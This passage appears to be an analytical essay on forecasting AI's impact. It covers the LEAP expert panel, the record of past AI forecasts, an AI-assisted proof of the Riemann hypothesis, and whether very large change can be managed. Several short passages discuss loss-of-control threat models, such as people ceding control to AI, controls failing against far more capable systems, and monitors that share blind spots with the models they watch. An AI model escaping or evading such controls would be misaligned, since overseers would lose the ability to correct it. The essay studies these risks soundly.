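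The small chance of level 10 still accounts for most of the effect that experts expect. If level 8 has an effect of 1, level 9 has 10 and level 10 has 100. Weighting these effects by the experts' probabilities gives a total of about 14 (0.35 + 2.4 + 11), four fifths of which comes from level 10. A government that planned only for the most likely outcome, a change as large as electricity, would ignore most of the expected effect.

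### The mistake in LEAP's first report

Forecasts are easy to misread, even for the people who publish them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the scenario that best described AI. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert's answer was 23%. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025), described this as a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. But an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid.

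The pseudonymous blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the two questions have different right answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then forecast that 26% of panelists will choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10). At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question. Nobody knows how many others did, so it is hard to tell what the 23% measures.

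The institute corrected its wording after Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem. Asking about votes was sensible because the institute can count them in 2030, whereas people may never agree on how fast AI progressed. The Richter question avoids this confusion by asking panelists what they themselves think is likely. But nobody can measure a technology's level, so it will be hard to say in 2040 who was right.

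### How good have AI forecasts been?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
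| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two test-score forecasts were far too low even though he had expected more than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

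These misses share a cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts on mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. Since forecasters made one large misjudgement rather than several separate ones, it would be rash to assume they will err in the same direction next time.

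Grading only the most famous predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 and had settled five by August. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The Ledger picks the most famous claims and holds them strictly to their dates, whereas Todd includes ordinary forecasts and allows a delay of up to a year. Both results are compatible with AI progressing faster than most people expected but more slowly than its boldest promoters predicted.

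### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Mathematics surprised forecasters most. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, only one of which had been solved before 2026. According to Todd, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve such a problem was about 2054.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers to a similar question from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median expert gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. The median superforecaster gave 20.5%.

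About 14 months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He had found the proof with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how he guided the model through months of repeated work. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out for people. Alpöge instead published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

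The primary record of those checks is the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof.

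A single success doesn't prove the panel's forecast wrong, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. The speed is more surprising, because if the 20% chance had been spread evenly from September 2025 to the end of 2030, the chance of a proof within the first 14 months would have been about 5%.

But the survey counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, so the panelists also had to forecast the institute's decision. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved earlier, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. If the Riemann proof takes that long from 2027, the institute will accept it in 2034, and the panel's question for 2030 could still resolve as "no". Someone who thought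 AI had a 40% chance of finding a proof in time, and that the institute then had a 50% chance of accepting it by 2030, would have answered 20%.

Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can matter as much as differences in opinion. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of December 2035. A solution counts only if an AI system worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the result. The Riemann proof wouldn't count because Alpöge guided the search.

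### From capability to social effect

The forecasters who underestimated AI's mathematical ability were right about the economy. Most of them expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that it has not had one. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about what AI can do and still be right about how it affects society. The Ledger also lists a miss of the opposite kind, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. AI has become useful for reading scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

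Knowing the date of the Riemann proof in advance would have been almost no help in predicting employment in 2040. A few people with a computer can prove a theorem, but changing how most people live also takes customers, laws, buildings and time. LEAP's early forecasts reflect this difference. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, more than four times the 2024 level, yet still expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% from January 2025 to the end of 2030. That is well below the 6.8% that recent trends implied.

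AI might be able to make these forecasts better than people do. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found human professionals ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025.

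Most ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, have clear answers fairly soon, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Alexander considers it an open question how well AI's success carries over to other types of question, such as what would follow if a certain party won. The size of AI's effect by 2040 is even less like anything that human or machine forecasters have practised on. A good record on elections is a reason to take their estimates seriously, but not to trust them to within a few percentage points.

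### Who gains from the claim?

DeBoer suspects that many people who expect a revolution want their times to be important because they want to be important themselves. That wish is surely common, but its effect on predictions is hard to find. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no tendency for people to put it just before the end of their own lives, as one might expect if they were hoping to see it. More than a third of the predictions did place it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is close enough to be exciting but too far away to be checked soon.

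DeBoer also accuses Yuval Noah Harari of making money from alarm by predicting a vast, imminent change in terms too vague to be proved wrong. Writers can profit this way. Readers can guard against it by asking when the change will come and how it will be measured, since a vague prediction is weak evidence even when the writer is sincere.

AI companies have the most obvious financial motive to call AI the largest change in history, because investors will pay more for a share in that than in a useful office tool. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) describes Anthropic's sale of shares to the public as the biggest in history. Torres notes that Alpöge discussed the timing of his announcement with the company's leaders. Neither fact casts doubt on the proof, because anyone can run the checkers without trusting Anthropic, but nobody can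 check a company's claim about the society of 2040 that way.

People who dismiss everything a company says can also go wrong. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had to judge whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He gave it considerable weight and put the chance of a solution by 2030 at 40%, twice the panel's median. Hassabis's timing was nearly right, but OpenAI, a rival, was first. It released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in September 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

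Sceptics have motives too. DeBoer writes for an audience, and some of his readers presumably come for the scepticism. People whose skills AI threatens may prefer to believe it is a fad, and a company worried about regulation may play down the jobs its products will replace. One reader of deBoer's essay applied his diagnosis to deBoer himself, and wondered whether he had an urge to believe that the present is just another unremarkable stretch of history.

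LEAP offers a modest test of how much self-interest matters. People who work in AI gain if others consider it important, while superforecasters joined the panel because of their record on geopolitics. Yet the two groups gave nearly the same answers on the Richter scale. Murphy and colleagues also found that the forecasts of industry employees, economists, computer scientists and policy researchers rarely differed by a statistically significant amount. Financial interest therefore probably explains little of the panel's answer. A shared mood could explain more, since they all read much the same news about AI.

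## Can AI be the largest change in history and still be manageable?

AI could be the largest change in history and still be manageable, because the first claim is about how much AI will change the world and the second is about whether people can keep its harms to an acceptable level. But the usual reason for confidence is that societies coped with cars, computers and the internet, which is weaker evidence the less AI resembles them. Anyone who holds both views needs another reason to expect success.

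### Four positions

| | People will probably keep its harms acceptable | They probably won't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is among the largest changes ever | Gates, January 2026 | Mowshowitz; Gates, August 2026, on the current course |
| AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology | Narayanan and Kapoor, broadly | No clear example |

Mowshowitz expects any substantial advance beyond "GPT-5-level" models, the generation after GPT-4, to take AI to at least level 9 on Silver's scale and probably to level 10. He thinks the odds at level 10 are against us. He worries mainly that people and companies that hand more decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, until people no longer controlled much. He thinks this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

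No prominent figure seems to think that AI is an ordinary technology with unmanageable risks. Acemoglu comes closest, since he expects small economic gains and worries about the harms, but he also argues that better policy could steer the technology. The position is still coherent, because governments can handle even a minor invention badly, as they did with leaded petrol for half a century.

A very large change can be manageable. Between the start of farming and 1800, the world's population grew by an average of only about 2% every 50 years, so most generations had little to adjust to. Electricity spread much faster and reached nearly every home in rich countries, where wiring codes and circuit breakers now keep deaths from it rare.

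Makrehchi considers AI's typical effects governable with audits, standards and liability law, but thinks the rare, extreme ones could escape any control we have. He also proposes signs to watch for. AI is following the usual pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years, but not if they are overwhelmed within months or harm grows faster than oversight.

The reassurance he draws from history is less convincing. He argues that societies eventually absorbed every earlier upheaval, but a society can absorb a change in this sense without having managed it. His examples include the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between Europe and the Americas after 1492. By many estimates, European diseases killed most of the native people of the Americas.

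### Why size weakens the precedent argument

Silver's level 8 includes cars, electricity and the internet, and historians know a lot about how people made each safer. He thinks at most about ten inventions belong at level 9. At level 10, Second Thoughts finds only one earlier event, the emergence of *Homo sapiens*. Nobody managed that event, and every other human species died out.

Freitas-Groff (2023) collected dozens of reference classes for superhuman AI, including the emergence of species much more intelligent than their relatives. He averaged the results, but he had to decide by intuition which classes deserved less weight, so the averages depend partly on his judgement.

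Someone who holds both views could reply that a very large change can still be a familiar one. AI might become the largest change in history by doing many familiar things at once, and fraud with a cloned voice is much the same crime whether AI ends up at level 8 or level 10. This reply works well for particular risks but less well for AI as a whole. People who rank AI above electricity usually do so because it can replace human thought, which is what makes it different from earlier technologies.

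### AI as a defence against AI

In 2023 Gates was confident that AI's risks were manageable partly because he thought AI could help solve many of the problems it causes, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals do.

For this to work, defenders have to find flaws and install the fixes before anyone attacks. If an AI system finds 1,000 flaws in a hospital's software and the hospital fixes 95% of them in time, 50 remain, and an attacker may need only one. Gates wrote in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of his August 2026 essay, that attackers were gaining new abilities faster than defenders could fix the weaknesses. He added that nobody had managed to separate the harmful abilities from the useful ones.

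The median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) agrees with that later view. The survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked the LEAP panel about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. So they think faster progress would help cybercriminals more than defenders.

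Defenders also need AI systems they can trust. A company that uses one model to monitor another gains little if both miss the same problems.

### Wealth that pays for the adjustment

The argument from wealth is unusual because it gets stronger as AI's effect on the economy gets larger. If AI raises output by a third, a government can compensate people who lose their jobs and still leave everyone else richer. Gates relies on this when he says that a country that AI has made rich could afford to protect some jobs.

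The money has to arrive in time, in a place where a government can tax it. Gates told Axios in August that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" but that most of the bad stuff was imminent. A country may also lose jobs without getting the profits. If an American AI system replaces call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government can't easily tax the company that gained. And money can't compensate people who have died, so this argument applies to lost wages and stolen savings but not to an epidemic.

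### Governments that slow things down

A large change spread over 50 years is easier to handle than the same change in five, so a government that can slow AI down can make the other defences work better. To slow AI down, it needs the legal power, a way to detect companies that disobey, and enough agreement with other countries that its own companies don't fall behind.

The United States has shown it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But both models were already on the market. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, and experts gave a 25% chance of this by 2028.

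An executive order that Trump signed the same month is weaker. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and it forbids officials from turning the tests into a licensing system. Gates asked GeekWire what result would count as dangerous and what would happen next. "The whole thing seems so empty to me", he said. He also described the problem of who would slow down first, since most people he talks to in the industry say they might do so if everyone else did.

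Restricting releases would not necessarily slow AI research, because a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. If the largest changes come from AI that improves AI, a government would have to monitor what companies do internally as well as control what they release.

### Early harms as a warning

People often fix a danger only after it has hurt someone. If AI causes a moderate disaster before it can cause a very large one, governments might tighten the rules in time.

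The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a moderate disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. The experts' figures therefore imply about a 31% chance of one by then. Some panellists said that events like this would lead governments to protect people before anything worse happened.

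A small disaster helps prevent a large one only if it comes first, resembles the large one, and changes what people do. A cyberattack on a power grid might lead to better grid security, but it would do little to prepare anyone for an engineered virus. Gates complains that AI companies are crossing danger thresholds they named themselves, which would mean that warning signs are not changing what those companies do.

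### Silver's chart

A chart in Silver's *On the Edge* shows how good or bad AI's effects might be at each level of his scale. Higher levels bring more extreme outcomes in both directions. This makes sense, because a technology that can hardly change anything can't do much harm, while one that could cure most diseases could probably also create new ones. At level 10, the chart shows only very good and very bad outcomes, with equal odds.

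Mowshowitz thinks the chart is too pessimistic about the lower levels and too optimistic about the top level. If AI stopped at level 7, he would put the chance of a substantially good outcome above 90%. At level 8, he still expects an extraordinarily good outcome, with at least 70% probability. He finds level 9 hard to imagine because AI that powerful would probably reach level 10 soon afterwards.

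He also noticed that most people who argue that AI will turn out fine claim that it won't reach a 10, not that we would survive one. If he is right, many apparent disagreements about whether AI is manageable are disagreements about how large a change it will be.

### A worked example

This table combines the LEAP panel experts' forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey with invented chances of successful management. The invented figures are illustrations, based only on the assumption that a larger change is harder to manage.

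| Level by 2040 | Experts' forecast | Invented chance that people manage it | Chance of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 or below | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 80% | 28.0% |
| 9 | 24% | 60% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% | 4.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 75.3% |

The overall chance of success is about 75%, but three quarters of that figure comes from cases in which AI is no larger than electricity or the internet. The chance that AI reaches level 10 and people manage it is 4.4%. If matching farming is enough to count as the largest change, the chance is still under 19%. The 75% mostly covers futures in which Gates's January claim about size is false, so it doesn't support both of his January claims together.

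Changing one input at a time shows how much each disagreement matters.

| Change | Overall chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75% |
| Success at level 10 is 10%, not 40% | 72% |
| Success at level 10 is 90%, not 40% | 81% |
| Success at level 9 is 30%, not 60% | 68% |
| Success at level 8 is 50%, not 80% | 65% |
| AI is probably ordinary (70%, 25%, 4% and 1% for the four levels) | 89% |
| AI is probably enormous (5%, 15%, 30% and 50%) | 55% |

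Disagreement about the size of AI's impact matters most here, moving the result by 34 points even though everyone uses the same chances of success at each level. It also determines how much the other disagreements matter. Under the panel's forecasts, an optimist and a pessimist about level 10 end up only nine points apart. If both thought AI was probably enormous, they would be 40 points apart, at 80% and 40%.

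The result changes if we count harm and not just the chance of failure. Suppose the harm from a failure grows with the size of the technology, tenfold for each level. Level 10 then accounts for about 86% of the expected harm but only about a quarter of the chance of failure. Raising the chance of success at level 10 from 40% to 70% would cut the expected harm by 43%, while guaranteeing success at level 8 would cut it by less than 1%.

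The LEAP panel made conditional forecasts for a narrower question, the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts it at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. This supports the assumption that more powerful AI is harder to manage. It does not mean that people have a 90% chance of managing it, because AI could ruin millions of careers, or kill 5% of humanity, without meeting the panel's definition of a catastrophe.

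### What *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the transition to AI would be slow, like the transition to electricity. At a workshop that July, people from both sides spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then helped Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the scenario's writers write down what they agreed on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025).

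They agree mainly about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They all expect AI to be a normal technology before strong AGI. When a normal technology takes over a task, the people who did it can usually move to another. Strong AGI would be at least as good as people at switching to new tasks, so people could no longer rely on moving. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade.

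Neither side in the exchange argues that familiar methods would be enough for the most powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly confident about the AI they expect, while *AI 2027* expresses worry about the AI it predicts, which fits Mowshowitz's observation about optimists. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think a system would need long experience of the real world to become that capable. They concede they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

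One disagreement is about whether AI's risks can be managed. Everyone in the exchange agrees that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls, such as limiting what a system can access, can provide much of the protection. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail once AI is far more capable than the people using it.

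They could still agree on several policies: independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and a ban on letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve their AI very quickly. These measures would be useful whether AI's effects turn out to be ordinary or enormous, but most would help governments see a danger without giving them the power to stop it. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it, which is a reason not to slow every use of AI equally.

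The group expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. That was too cautious, at least in mathematics, because GeekRadar reported in December 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their own theory, explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The two sides can agree on audits much more easily than on what the auditors will see.

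### Which risks does the verdict cover?

Any single figure for "AI's risks", including the 75% above, combines very different dangers. Most people would call the management of job losses or disinformation a success even if it left some people unemployed or some voters deceived, but the same standard would be disastrous for biological weapons.

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts, and the defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one. If they are trying to defraud bank customers, about one customer loses money, which the bank can refund. If they are trying to release an engineered virus, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring that below 1%, the defences would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each attempt. A virus also spreads by itself once released, which is why Steinhardt singles out engineered pathogens in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.

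The 2023 essay gives little reason for confidence about such cases. Gates mentioned bioterrorism in one sentence, as a reason not to pause AI development. He discussed cyberattacks at more length but hoped that defenders with AI would keep up, and he explicitly left out AI with goals of its own. By January 2026 he was comparing an AI-assisted biological attack with Covid-19 (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*). In August he told readers of The Philadelphia Inquirer that a few people with advanced AI could develop pathogens, and he called for international agreements to restrict the most extreme risks.

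Losing control of an AI system could leave people unable to correct anything it does, whereas a government can correct a bad retraining programme. Cyberattacks fall between the two. A company can restore stolen files from a backup, but if an attack cuts a hospital's power, patients may die.

Even if one of these dangers is unlikely to be managed, the others may still be manageable. A country can improve its unemployment insurance without knowing how to stop an engineered virus, which requires quite different measures. One measure Gates suggested to GeekWire is mandatory monitoring of every AI model that can design new molecules, including free ones, with rules to prevent anyone from copying a model and removing the monitoring. He called this common sense but said he had seen no specific proposal to do it. Such a rule would also have to deal with models that people have already downloaded.
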